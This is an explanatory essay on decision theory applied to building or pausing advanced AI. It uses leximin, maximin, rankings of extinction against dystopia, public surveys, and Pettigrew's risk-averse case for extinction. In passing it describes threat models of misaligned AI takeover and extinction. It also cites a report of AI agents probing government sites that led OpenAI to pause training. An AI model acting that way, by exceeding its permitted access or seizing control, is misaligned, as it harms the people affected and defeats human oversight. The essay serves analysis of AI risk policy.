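# Second-worst outcomes of building or pausing advanced AI

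## Why a tie at extinction calls for a second comparison

Advanced AI here means artificial intelligence with general ability at or beyond the human level. Several companies are trying to build it, and people who study the subject disagree about whether they should. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nations should enforce a global ban, because they think building advanced AI would almost certainly cause human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a world without advanced AI is not safe either, so the choice is between different risky paths.

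Extinction means the death of all humans with no successor of moral worth. Building advanced AI can lead to extinction, and so can refusing to build it, though usually by a longer route. The two options therefore tie if we compare only their worst possible results. One way to break the tie is to compare their second-worst results, then their third-worst if those also tie, and so on. Decision theorists call this procedure leximin.

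### What building and pausing involve

Building means continuing to develop and deploy AI up to and beyond human-level general ability, without a deliberate halt. Pausing means deliberately halting work on the most capable systems. Bostrom describes three quite different forms a pause can take.

In the mildest kind of pause, a developer that is ahead of its competitors uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no regulator, and it ends once a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop too. Bostrom doubts that developers can do much of this now, because it is unclear who is ahead and any lead is a few months.

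A government can also impose a moratorium on the developers in its own country. Such a halt can last much longer. It also risks creating bureaucracy and pushing work into the military, particularly if the law exempts national security. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to outlast its purpose if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatizes the technology.

The most demanding form of pause is an international prohibition. With good verification, it could close the military loophole, but development could then continue nowhere, which makes a permanent halt more likely. If verification were poor, work would continue in the least cooperative states or in secret. Bostrom also mentions a smaller version, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centers are idle.

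OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 were of the mildest form, because the company chose them itself and they covered only its own models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September the company halted training again and meant to resume once it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). From here on, "pausing" means a long halt that governments enforce.

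### How either option could end in extinction

The route from building is the more familiar one. Developers try to align an AI system, which means getting it to pursue the goals they intend, and they fail. The system is more capable than the people who might correct it, and what it does in pursuit of its own goals kills everyone. (Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so a failure of alignment can also lead to a takeover that people survive.)

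A pause can also end in extinction. If governments agree to stop, each has a reason to cheat, because whoever continues alone gains an advantage. A government that cheats will hide its work, so its project will have fewer outsiders checking it and perhaps a weaker safety team, and the system it produces can be as misaligned as any other. Even if no one cheats, chips and algorithms may keep improving during the ban, as Bostrom points out, until someone can run a dangerous system on consumer hardware and no government can stop it.

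Extinction could also happen without AI, for example through an engineered pathogen. Bostrom expects such risks to grow as other powerful technologies appear, and he thinks advanced AI could help counter them, so a pause would leave people facing them without that help for longer.

He gives no estimate of how likely any of this is. Most of his examples of pauses going wrong stop well short of extinction, and a covert project or a pandemic would need several further steps to kill every human being. His remark that everyone dies if nobody builds it refers to people now alive, who will die of age or disease, as about 170,000 people do every day, but humanity continues because others are born. The case for extinction under a pause therefore shows only that it is possible, through a fairly long chain of events, which is enough for a rule that ignores likelihood.

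### Maximin and the tie

The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses it as a possible guide to regulating AI and borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either receiving 100 dollars or being shot, while option B leads to either receiving 50 dollars or getting a slap on the wrist. If nobody can assign probabilities to these outcomes, maximin recommends B, because a slap is better than being shot.

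According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, applying the rule requires only knowing the possible outcomes and ranking them from worse to better. How much worse one outcome is than another makes no difference.

Maximin ranks building and pausing AI equal, because the worst outcome of each is extinction, and it offers no way to break the tie. The same problem arises outside AI policy. *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin* (Fortemps and Pirlot, 2004) gives the example of a manager who assigns five tasks to five workers and scores how much each worker likes the result. One assignment yields scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Another yields 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. Nobody is worse off under the second assignment and two people are better off, yet maximin ranks the assignments equal because the lowest score in both is 0.4. Researchers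 call this the drowning effect, because the lowest score drowns out differences among the others.

### Leximin

Leximin keeps maximin's starting point and adds a tie-break. It works on states, where a state is a way the world might be that does not depend on the choice, such as alignment being very hard. Each option has one outcome in each state. Suppose there are $n$ states, and give every outcome a number so that higher means better. Sort building's numbers from worst to best and call them $b_{(1)} \le b_{(2)} \le \dots \le b_{(n)}$. Do the same for pausing to get $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(n)}$. Then:

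- maximin prefers building if $b_{(1)} > p_{(1)}$, and ties if the two are equal;
- leximin finds the first place $i$ at which $b_{(i)}$ and $p_{(i)}$ differ, and prefers whichever option has the higher number there. It ties only if the two lists are identical all the way down.

In the workers' case the lists first differ at the fourth place, 0.6 against 0.7, so leximin picks the second assignment.

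Here is how it goes for AI, with four invented states.

| State | Building | Pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alignment is out of reach, and secret projects get around any ban | Extinction | Extinction |
| 2. Alignment works only in part, and a ban would hold | Partial misaligned takeover | Stagnation |
| 3. Alignment works, but institutions cannot resist whoever holds a strong instrument of control | Extreme power concentration | Authoritarian enforcement |
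| 4. Alignment works, institutions are sound, and an engineered pandemic is coming that only advanced AI could soften | Good outcome | Non-AI catastrophe |

In a partial misaligned takeover, AI systems with unintended goals gain control of much or all of the world, but some or all humans survive. In extreme power concentration, one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over a state or the world. In authoritarian enforcement, the surveillance and coercion used to enforce a pause turn into lasting oppressive rule. Stagnation is a long or permanent end to major technological and economic progress.

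To compare the options we need an order. Assume this one, from worst to best: extinction, partial takeover, non-AI catastrophe, power concentration, authoritarian enforcement, stagnation, good outcome. People dispute nearly every step of it, including whether extinction belongs at the bottom, and a different order can reverse the result. Sorting each column gives two lists:

| Place | Building | Pausing |
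|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | Extinction | Extinction |
| 2 | Partial misaligned takeover | Non-AI catastrophe |
| 3 | Extreme power concentration | Authoritarian enforcement |
| 4 | Good outcome | Stagnation |

Building and pausing both have extinction as their worst outcome, so the rule compares their second-worst outcomes. These come from different states, with building leading to a partial takeover in state 2 and pausing to a non-AI catastrophe, a pandemic, in state 4. The assumed order ranks the pandemic as less bad, so pausing wins and the comparison stops. It never reaches building's much better best case, so making that outcome ten times as good would not change the result. The rule also doesn't use probabilities, so someone who thought state 4 nearly certain would get the same verdict, although building is far better than pausing in that state.

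### Why the extinctions cancel

In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979), the economist Eric Maskin derives leximin from more basic conditions. Two of them explain why extinction on one side cancels extinction on the other, a step that may otherwise seem arbitrary.

One condition is that the labels of states do not matter. If nobody has any idea which state is more likely, swapping the labels of states 1 and 4 should not change the choice. The choice therefore depends only on the collection of outcomes each option might have, not on which state each outcome belongs to, so the outcomes can be sorted.

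The other condition lets the chooser delete any state in which all the options do equally well or badly. In state 1 everyone dies whatever we choose, so it gives us no reason to prefer either option, and we can decide on the remaining three states. In those, the worst outcome of building is a partial takeover and the worst outcome of pausing is a non-AI catastrophe, so ordinary maximin now gives the same answer as leximin. Maximin on its own violates this condition. If it favors one option and we then add a state in which every option leads to extinction, it ranks the options as equal.

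Maskin proves that leximin is the only rule that meets these two conditions and several others. The others include requirements that an option wins if it is no worse in any case and better in at least one, that only the order of outcomes counts, and that the chooser does not always act as if the best will happen.

However, the two extinctions cancel only if they are exactly equally bad, so a small difference in judgment can change leximin's result. If someone judges extinction under a pause to be very slightly less bad, perhaps because it would come decades later and more people would have lived full lives first, there is no tie, and pausing wins on the worst outcome alone. Building now wins if they judge it very slightly worse, and the takeover in second place then no longer affects the result.

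### Counting states

A more awkward problem is that each place in the list belongs to a state, and the number of states depends on how finely we describe the world.

Change the example so that extinction strikes in different states. In state 1 building still leads to extinction, but pausing leads to a non-AI catastrophe. In state 4 building still leads to a good outcome, but pausing leads to extinction. The sorted lists are exactly what they were, and pausing still wins at the second place. Now someone notices that state 4 covers two situations, one in which a covert project kills everyone and one in which a pandemic does, and writes them down separately. There are five states, and pausing leads to extinction in two of them:

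| Place | Building | Pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | Extinction | Extinction |
| 2 | Partial misaligned takeover | Extinction |
| 3 | Extreme power concentration | Non-AI catastrophe |
| 4 | Good outcome | Authoritarian enforcement |
| 5 | Good outcome | Stagnation |

The second comparison is now between a takeover under building and extinction under pausing, so building wins, even though nothing about the world has changed. If the same person had split state 1 instead, extinction would have filled two places on building's side and pausing would still have won.

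Maskin has a condition that rules this out: dividing a state into several substates should not affect the choice. He says this condition captures the idea of complete ignorance more than any other. Maximin satisfies it, but leximin satisfies only a weakened version, which applies when no outcome of one option ties with any outcome of another. In the changed example, both options can end in extinction, so the weakened version does not apply. In the original example, however, extinction occurs in the same state for both options, so we can delete that state. The remaining outcomes are all different, so splitting states 2, 3 or 4 does not change the winner.

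So anyone comparing second-worst outcomes must first settle whether extinction under building and extinction under pausing happen in the same states. Fortemps and Pirlot describe an alternative tie-break, DiscriMin, that avoids part of this difficulty. It drops every state in which the two options have equal results and applies maximin to the rest. In the original example it favors pausing, as leximin does, and repeating a state does not affect it. But in the changed example there is no shared extinction state to drop, so DiscriMin returns to the tie. It can also rank A level with B, and B level with C, while ranking A above C. That hardly matters with only two options, so the renewed tie is the more serious drawback.

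### Why anyone would decide this way

Most analysts would rather use probabilities. Bostrom does. In his simplest model people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless launching it kills everyone at once, which happens with probability $x$. Launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

that is, if $x$ is below about 97%. No tie arises here, because the calculation weighs the good outcome against the bad one. But it needs a value for $x$, or at least confidence that $x$ is not above 97%. It also measures outcomes only by the years that people now alive can expect.

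Sunstein doubts that anyone can say with good reason whether the chance of horrific harm from AI over the next fifty years is 10% or 60%. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, meaning that the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. Sunstein adds that the pure form is rare in regulation, where officials can often at least put bounds on a probability.

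Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case. A person who is averse to ambiguity and lacks sharp probabilities decides as if the unfavorable ones were true. A person who is averse to risk holds that worse scenarios deserve more attention even when their probabilities are known. Buchak thinks risk aversion is the better foundation for precaution. The distinction matters for AI because better forecasts would weaken the case for a worst-case rule if it rests on ambiguity aversion, but not if it rests on risk aversion. Buchak also shows how either attitude can support giving bad scenarios more weight without giving them all of it. Leximin is more extreme, since it ignores better outcomes once a difference between worse ones has decided the comparison.

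The best-known defense of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule reasonable only in special circumstances. According to Sunstein, these are that there are no reliable probabilities, that the chooser cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and that the rejected options have outcomes one can hardly accept. AI fits these conditions poorly. Sunstein himself says that eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, which are hard to disregard. And if extinction is possible whether we build or pause, the rule cannot guarantee a tolerable minimum. A defender of leximin can answer that we should set aside the state in which everyone dies regardless and apply Rawls's reasoning to the rest. In the example, though, pausing would then guarantee only that the outcome is no worse than a catastrophe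 such as an engineered pandemic.

Sunstein proposes asking how much is at stake in the comparison, even without probabilities. Suppose one option's best and worst results are 10 and −5, and another's are 15 and −6. Maximin selects the first, which is a poor choice if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large. Leximin has the same problem when it compares second-worst outcomes. If a partial takeover is only marginally worse than a non-AI catastrophe, leximin gives up the good outcome for a very small improvement. Its defenders must argue either that the second-worst outcomes differ greatly or that no one can measure such differences.

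### Manson's objection

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson objected to a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) sets out his argument. This version, which Manson calls the catastrophe principle, calls for precautions against any activity that might, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe. Manson replied that the precautions might also, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe. His argument resembles a well-known answer to Pascal's wager. Pascal held that the mere possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God, and critics answered that there might equally be a God who punishes people for believing out of caution.

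Applied to AI, Manson's objection produces a tie at extinction, because a pause is a precaution that might end in extinction too. Leximin accepts the tie and compares the second-worst outcomes, but his argument can be repeated there. For all anyone knows, a pause could end in a partial takeover through a covert project, and building could end in stagnation if a frightened public shut everything down after an accident. If bare possibility is enough to put an outcome on an option's list, every outcome belongs on both lists. If each outcome also has one state per option, leximin ties at every place.

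The obvious remedy is to require some evidence before an outcome counts. Turner and Hartzell agree that Manson chose the weakest possible requirement as his target, but they point out that strengthening it raises the question of how much evidence is enough, which they call the threshold problem. If the standard is too high, the principle no longer applies under scientific uncertainty, the situation it was meant for.

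Whether leximin can help choose between building and pausing depends on how plausible an outcome must be to count. A strict standard might admit extinction from misaligned AI but exclude extinction from a pause, which requires many further steps. Maximin would then favor pausing, with no tie to break. With no standard at all, the two options can tie at every level. Second-worst outcomes decide the matter only under a standard between these two, where extinction is a credible result of both options but the outcomes ranked below it still differ. Gardiner asks that the outcomes considered be "realistic", which suggests an intermediate standard but doesn't specify its limits. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made a judgment about its probability.

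## How bad outcomes are ranked, and whether extinction comes last

The four-state example assumed one order of outcomes, with extinction at the bottom and a partial misaligned takeover just above it. People draw up different orders because they count different things as bad. Four measures of badness matter most here: harm to people now alive, total value including future generations, loss of freedom, and irreversibility. This is roughly how they sort the five candidates for second place:

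| Measure | Tends to come last | Tends to be least bad |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people now alive | Non-AI catastrophe | Stagnation |
| Total value, including future generations | Partial misaligned takeover | Non-AI catastrophe |
| Loss of freedom | Extreme power concentration | Stagnation |
| Irreversibility | Partial misaligned takeover | Non-AI catastrophe |

One way to rank outcomes is by harm to the roughly eight billion people now alive, counting deaths, suffering and lost years of life. A severe pandemic or nuclear war kills a huge number of people, whereas a ruler or AI system that seizes power may kill many or few. The non-AI catastrophe therefore tends to rank last, unless the takeover also kills on that scale. Stagnation looks mild compared with life today, because people go on living much as they do now, but compared with the much longer lives in Bostrom's model, everyone alive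 loses most of the years they might have had.

Total value counts everyone who will ever live, so a bad outcome's duration matters far more than its initial death toll. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Pettigrew (2022) calculates the losses in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, the future holds $10^{19}$ years of human life. A war that kills 99% of people, followed by a thousand years of recovery, would eliminate just under 8 trillion of those years, less than a millionth of the total, while extinction would eliminate them all. A catastrophe that humanity recovers from is therefore the mildest candidate on this measure. An AI takeover tends to come last, because the AI systems would hold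 the resources that future people could have used and might use them for something worthless. A human ruler might use the same resources well or badly.

Loss of freedom means people have less ability to run their own lives and choose who governs them. Power concentration is probably worse for freedom than authoritarian enforcement, since a ruler with advanced AI can watch and coerce people more thoroughly than a government that has given up the most capable systems. Someone who cares mainly about self-government would rank the AI takeover as worst, because it leaves no human in charge. But an AI system whose goals don't involve people might not interfere in their daily lives, whereas a human ruler usually wants obedience.

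*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, explains how advanced AI could make a regime permanent. Digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check their goals against the original version, so they could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Both candidates from building AI therefore rank near the bottom on reversibility, and the takeover ranks last because no human is left who could choose to give up power. The candidates from pausing are easier to undo as long as nobody has advanced AI. They can still lead to lock-in, for example if a dictator uses ten years in power to secure twenty more and acquires advanced AI during that time.

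The non-AI catastrophe ranks worst on one measure and least bad on two others. In the four-state example, pausing was the better choice because a pandemic ranked as less bad than a takeover. Someone who considers only harm to people now alive could reverse that ranking and choose building.

### Catastrophes that people survive

Writers on the long-term future often group extinction with some outcomes that people survive. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he divides such catastrophes into four classes based on technological maturity, which a civilization reaches, roughly, when it has developed most of the capabilities that are physically possible.

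- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that nobody can put right.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides existential catastrophes into three classes: extinction; unrecoverable collapse, in which civilization falls and never recovers; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a permanently bad form.

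Bostrom would class a permanent takeover that people survive, or a permanent dictatorship that rests on advanced AI, as a flawed realization, and Ord would class either as a dystopia. Ord would also call a pause enforced forever by authoritarian means a dystopia, but it fits Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation better than flawed realization, because a society that never develops advanced AI probably never reaches technological maturity. Ord has no separate class for stagnation, so he would have to call a free and comfortable society that stopped developing a dystopia or leave it out. Both lists include a pandemic or nuclear war only if humanity dies out or never recovers.

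These lists group outcomes but don't rank them. *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper by its publisher, the research organisation Forethought, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction. "Roughly" is too imprecise for leximin, which requires knowing whether a given dystopia is worse than extinction, better, or exactly as bad.

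### What surveys show

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public a version of Parfit's question. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. In the British control group, 213 of 257 people (83%) ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked those 213 whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Only 50 (23%) chose the second, the answer expected of people who find extinction uniquely bad.

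Other participants saw altered versions. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A further version reminded participants that survivors of a catastrophe could recover and go on to a long future, while extinction would end that future. The last described a utopia that humanity would reach unless it died out. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order:

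| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the two public samples, every difference from the control group was statistically significant except the American result for sterility. Most people seem to start by considering harm to those now alive, and by that measure 80% dying is nearly as bad as everyone dying. Many move towards total value once someone mentions the future, and more do so if that future is wonderful. For leximin, the ranking matters more than the size of the gaps, and most participants agreed on the ranking. But people can recover from a disaster that kills 80%, and Schubert and colleagues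 did not include a catastrophe that leaves people alive under permanent oppression.

Not everyone thinks extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 579 people in two American samples and one Chinese sample. In each sample, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within about a century would be bad, between 21% and 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. Someone who is neutral about extinction would presumably consider a miserable dystopia worse.

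No survey found for this report asks people directly to rank dystopia against extinction. The closest is in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), in which 396 American voters and 118 AI experts rated the impact of 18 risks from negligible to catastrophic in October 2023. The risks included extinction and a dystopia in which AI replaces the world's governments with a regime most people find unacceptable. People who rated one of these two highly tended to rate the other highly too (the correlation was 0.73 among experts and 0.66 among voters), but that doesn't show which they thought worse. Participants also rated each risk on a separate page, so they never had to choose between them.

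Other surveys combine extinction and disempowerment in a single question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from the audience at a Harvard event. The average answer before the event was about 50%. Neither result shows how respondents would rank extinction against disempowerment.

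### Outcomes worse than extinction

Extinction leaves nobody to suffer or be oppressed. If outcomes are ranked by total value, any future that contains more bad than good is worse than extinction, after which the total stops changing. Researchers who study outcomes of vast and lasting suffering call them suffering risks, or s-risks.

MacAskill and Assadi describe an extreme case that they call common-sense infernotopia, in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating pain. They imagine a technology that would either end civilization painlessly before this begins or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, which they find fairly plausible, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. By contrast, a utopia ten times as large doesn't seem nearly ten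 times as good. They conclude that there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, because making a hell bigger always makes it worse.

Most people would accept that this hell is worse than extinction. Ordinary dystopias are harder to rank. People under a harsh dictatorship may still find their lives worth living, and if so, a ranking by total value puts their world above extinction. Someone who values freedom above all else might disagree. Extinction also kills everyone now alive, which most dictatorships don't do, so a person who counts only harm to the living will usually rank extinction as worse.

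### Pettigrew's case for preferring extinction

Extinction could also be the better thing to aim for even if a miserable future is very unlikely. Pettigrew argues for this, on certain assumptions. He supposes that someone can do nothing, give money to a fund that works for a long happy future, or give it to one that works for a quiet end to humanity. He considers four futures and measures value in years of extremely happy life, with $\varepsilon$ standing for one in ten billion:

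| Future | Value | Chance if the donor does nothing | Change from the happy future fund | Change from the quiet end fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | $10^{19}$ | 1 in a million | $+3\varepsilon$ | $-2\varepsilon$ |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | $10^{13}$ | Nearly 99.9% | $+2\varepsilon$ | $-2\varepsilon$ |
| Extinction within a century | $10^{6}$ | 1 in 1,000 | $-6\varepsilon$ | $+6\varepsilon$ |
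| Long and miserable | $-10^{19}$ | 1 in a billion | $+\varepsilon$ | $-2\varepsilon$ |

The important entry is the $+\varepsilon$ in the bottom row. Trying to secure a long and happy future may secure only a long one, so it also makes the miserable future slightly more likely. In an ordinary expected-value calculation, that added risk doesn't matter much. The happy future fund adds about $3\varepsilon \times 10^{19}$ and subtracts $\varepsilon \times 10^{19}$, a net gain of two billion years of very happy life.

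Pettigrew then replaces expected value with the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion. It starts from an option's worst value and adds each improvement, with a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. For four outcomes with values $u_1 < u_2 < u_3 < u_4$, where $p_i$ is the chance of getting at least $u_i$, the value of the option is

$$u_1 + R(p_2)(u_2 - u_1) + R(p_3)(u_3 - u_2) + R(p_4)(u_4 - u_3).$$

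If $R(p) = p$, this is the ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person has a function such as $R(p) = p^n$ with $n$ above 1, which shrinks small chances of good results. With $n = 1.5$, a coin toss between seeing 100 new species of bird and seeing none is worth the same as seeing about 35 species for certain. At this fairly mild level of risk aversion, a small change in the chance of the miserable future counts about a thousand times as much as an equal change in the chance of the happy one. The happy future fund now does harm on balance, and the quiet end fund does best.

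Pettigrew then argues that even people who like risk should choose this way when their decision could harm others. He imagines a climber who leads seven companions and must decide for the group whether to attempt a dangerous stretch near the summit. Five of the eight would attempt it, and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because a decision that could seriously injure people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. On this view, if many of the people affected by extinction or survival are risk-averse, everyone should decide as the cautious would.

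One way to resist the argument is to change what counts as valuable. If art and science are good in themselves, they add value to the happy future, and nothing in the miserable future subtracts a matching amount. Pettigrew accepts that this could reverse the result if the added value is large enough, but he thinks the move looks ad hoc. He finds the claim that human existence is good in itself less convincing. He says people value humanity for what it might do, and in the miserable future it never does those things. He also doesn't think we owe survival to earlier generations, who presumably wanted humanity to continue in a form they would have approved of.

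Critics can also reject Buchak's theory. Suppose a birdwatcher faces two choices in turn. Each time she can see 49 new species for certain or gamble on seeing 100 or none, and the second gamble succeeds exactly when the first fails. If she is cautious both times, she sees 98 species, although taking both gambles would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows both choices are coming, she will plan for them together and take both gambles. If she doesn't know, a bad combined result doesn't prove that she chose irrationally, since people who maximize expected value can also suffer similar losses when they get new information.

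A bigger weakness may be that the argument compares only two funds. The quiet end fund wins because it makes the miserable future less likely. A third fund that reduced that risk just as much without ending humanity, perhaps by making slavery or dictatorship harder to establish, would be better still. The argument is therefore a reason to guard against miserable futures, and it favors extinction only if nothing else prevents them equally well.

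The calculation doesn't apply under maximin or leximin, because all three choices leave some chance of the miserable future and both rules ignore probabilities, so a slightly smaller chance makes no difference. The ranking still applies, with the long miserable future below extinction.

### When extinction is only the second-worst outcome

Suppose that in state 3 of the original example, where alignment works but institutions are weak, building leads to lasting mass suffering instead of ordinary power concentration. The sorted lists become:

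| Place | Building | Pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | Lasting mass suffering | Extinction |
| 2 | Extinction | Non-AI catastrophe |
| 3 | Partial misaligned takeover | Authoritarian enforcement |
| 4 | Good outcome | Stagnation |

Pausing is now the better choice under maximin, because the worst outcome of pausing is extinction and the worst outcome of building is something worse than extinction. Leximin compares second-worst outcomes only when the worst ones tie, so it gives the same result here. The second-worst outcome of building, which is now extinction, doesn't affect the decision.

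If pausing can lead to equally bad suffering, perhaps because the regime that enforces the pause turns out just as cruel in state 3, the worst outcomes tie again. The second-worst outcomes also tie, since both are extinction, so the next comparison is between the third-worst outcomes, the takeover and the pandemic.

But such a tie is unlikely. Extinction is much the same however it happens, while suffering varies in scale, so one option can nearly always produce more of it than the other. The hell that MacAskill and Assadi describe uses the resources of the whole solar system, and people would probably need advanced AI to control them. The miserable future in Pettigrew's table requires only that a small oligarchy enslave ten billion people on Earth, which a pause does not rule out. Maximin therefore favors pausing if both options can lead to hells and building can lead to a larger one. A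 covert project that develops advanced AI during a pause could remove this difference by making the same resources available.

### The view that futures are all or nothing

A different argument implies that milder dystopias are nearly as bad as extinction. It starts from a view that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which holds that whatever we do, the future will almost certainly be either extremely good or close to worthless. A permanent dictatorship whose subjects lived tolerable lives would then be about as bad as extinction, because both would lose nearly all the value the future could have had.

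Dichotomy supports a principle that Bostrom calls Maxipok, which says that people acting for the general good should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi reject both, and they use an example that resembles an enforced pause. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. Let $P$ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the value of the future if we do, and count a catastrophe as zero. Changing from the baseline $b$ to the new policy $x$ then changes expected value by

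$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

The first term is the gain from a better chance of survival, and the second is the change in the quality of the future. If the undamaged future is worth 1, the world government adds 0.01 by improving the chance of survival and subtracts 0.05 by lowering the future's quality, for a net loss of 0.04. It would still be the right choice under maxipok. It would also be the right choice under maximin, even if it destroyed 90% of the future's value, because a poor future is still better than none.

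The first of three arguments that might support Dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that a good enough civilization will gradually approach the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. Defenders could respond that very rich people run out of selfish uses for money and spend the rest on doing good. But some selfish wishes have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible, and people with sincere moral aims may be wrong about what is good and, for example, build endless temples.

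Another argument is that value has a ceiling. A world of a hundred billion happy and free people already seems close to the best we could want, so perhaps most futures in which humanity survives come near the limit. But badness would still have no floor. A hell would then be far worse than a slightly cruel future, so the bad futures would not cluster near zero. MacAskill and Assadi add that there are about $10^{22}$ star systems within reach. If a good life for everyone around one star system is near the ceiling, even a tiny chance that someone devotes all the systems to suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

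The remaining defense is that the best uses of resources are at least a thousand times better than nearly all others, so any society that misses them achieves almost nothing. There is some evidence of such extremes in human experience. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi leave the question open.

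They also raise two general objections. First, different groups may divide the future's resources, and if some use their share well and others badly, the total value can fall anywhere between worthless and excellent. Second, nobody knows which theory of value is right, and averaging over the possible theories tends to give values between those two extremes.

The point about divided resources is persuasive for a world with many powers, but it doesn't help much with a takeover or an extreme concentration of power, where a single agent controls almost everything. How far such a world ranks above extinction depends on what that agent wants. A human ruler could want many different things, so Dichotomy looks weak there too, but it looks much stronger for an AI system that wants something worthless. MacAskill and Assadi themselves describe a misaligned superintelligence that creates a future of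 almost no value but keeps some humans alive, as people have done with giant pandas.

Some people claim that dictatorships and other political disasters always end eventually and only extinction is permanent, which would rank a dystopia far above extinction on total value. But MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, because of advanced AI and because distant star systems may be easy to defend once settled.

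### How plausible an outcome must be

Anyone can describe an outcome with enough suffering to rank below extinction, and under maximin or leximin that outcome would decide the choice, however unlikely it was. The evidence threshold needed to meet Manson's objection therefore matters even more for outcomes ranked below extinction.

Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, examines how a minimum threshold of evidence for taking precautions could work. The threshold resembles the legal principle of *de minimis*, that courts should not concern themselves with trifles, and the philosopher Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". Hopster thinks it should exclude, for example, the fear that some choice will lead to the extinction of all species after centuries of suffering, when the evidence is extremely weak. He accepts that a greater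 threat can justify action on less evidence, but only if the threat has passed the minimum. Otherwise people could justify any precaution by imagining a sufficiently terrible result.

Sunstein worries that calling an outcome unrealistic already judges its probability. This is less serious if, as Hopster argues, probabilities are unclear rather than absent. Any reason to think an outcome realistic already gives it some probability, though perhaps only a wide range such as 1% to 18%, from a model we may not trust. To decide whether a particular outcome counts as realistic, Hopster would multiply the probability that the evidence gives by the probability that the evidence is sound. If an argument gives a 1% chance of lasting mass suffering from AI, and we think there is a one in ten chance that the argument is sound, the result is 0.1%. Weak evidence for a specific outcome therefore makes it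 less likely to count. But when the evidence about how bad things could get is weak, the true worst case may be worse than the models suggest.

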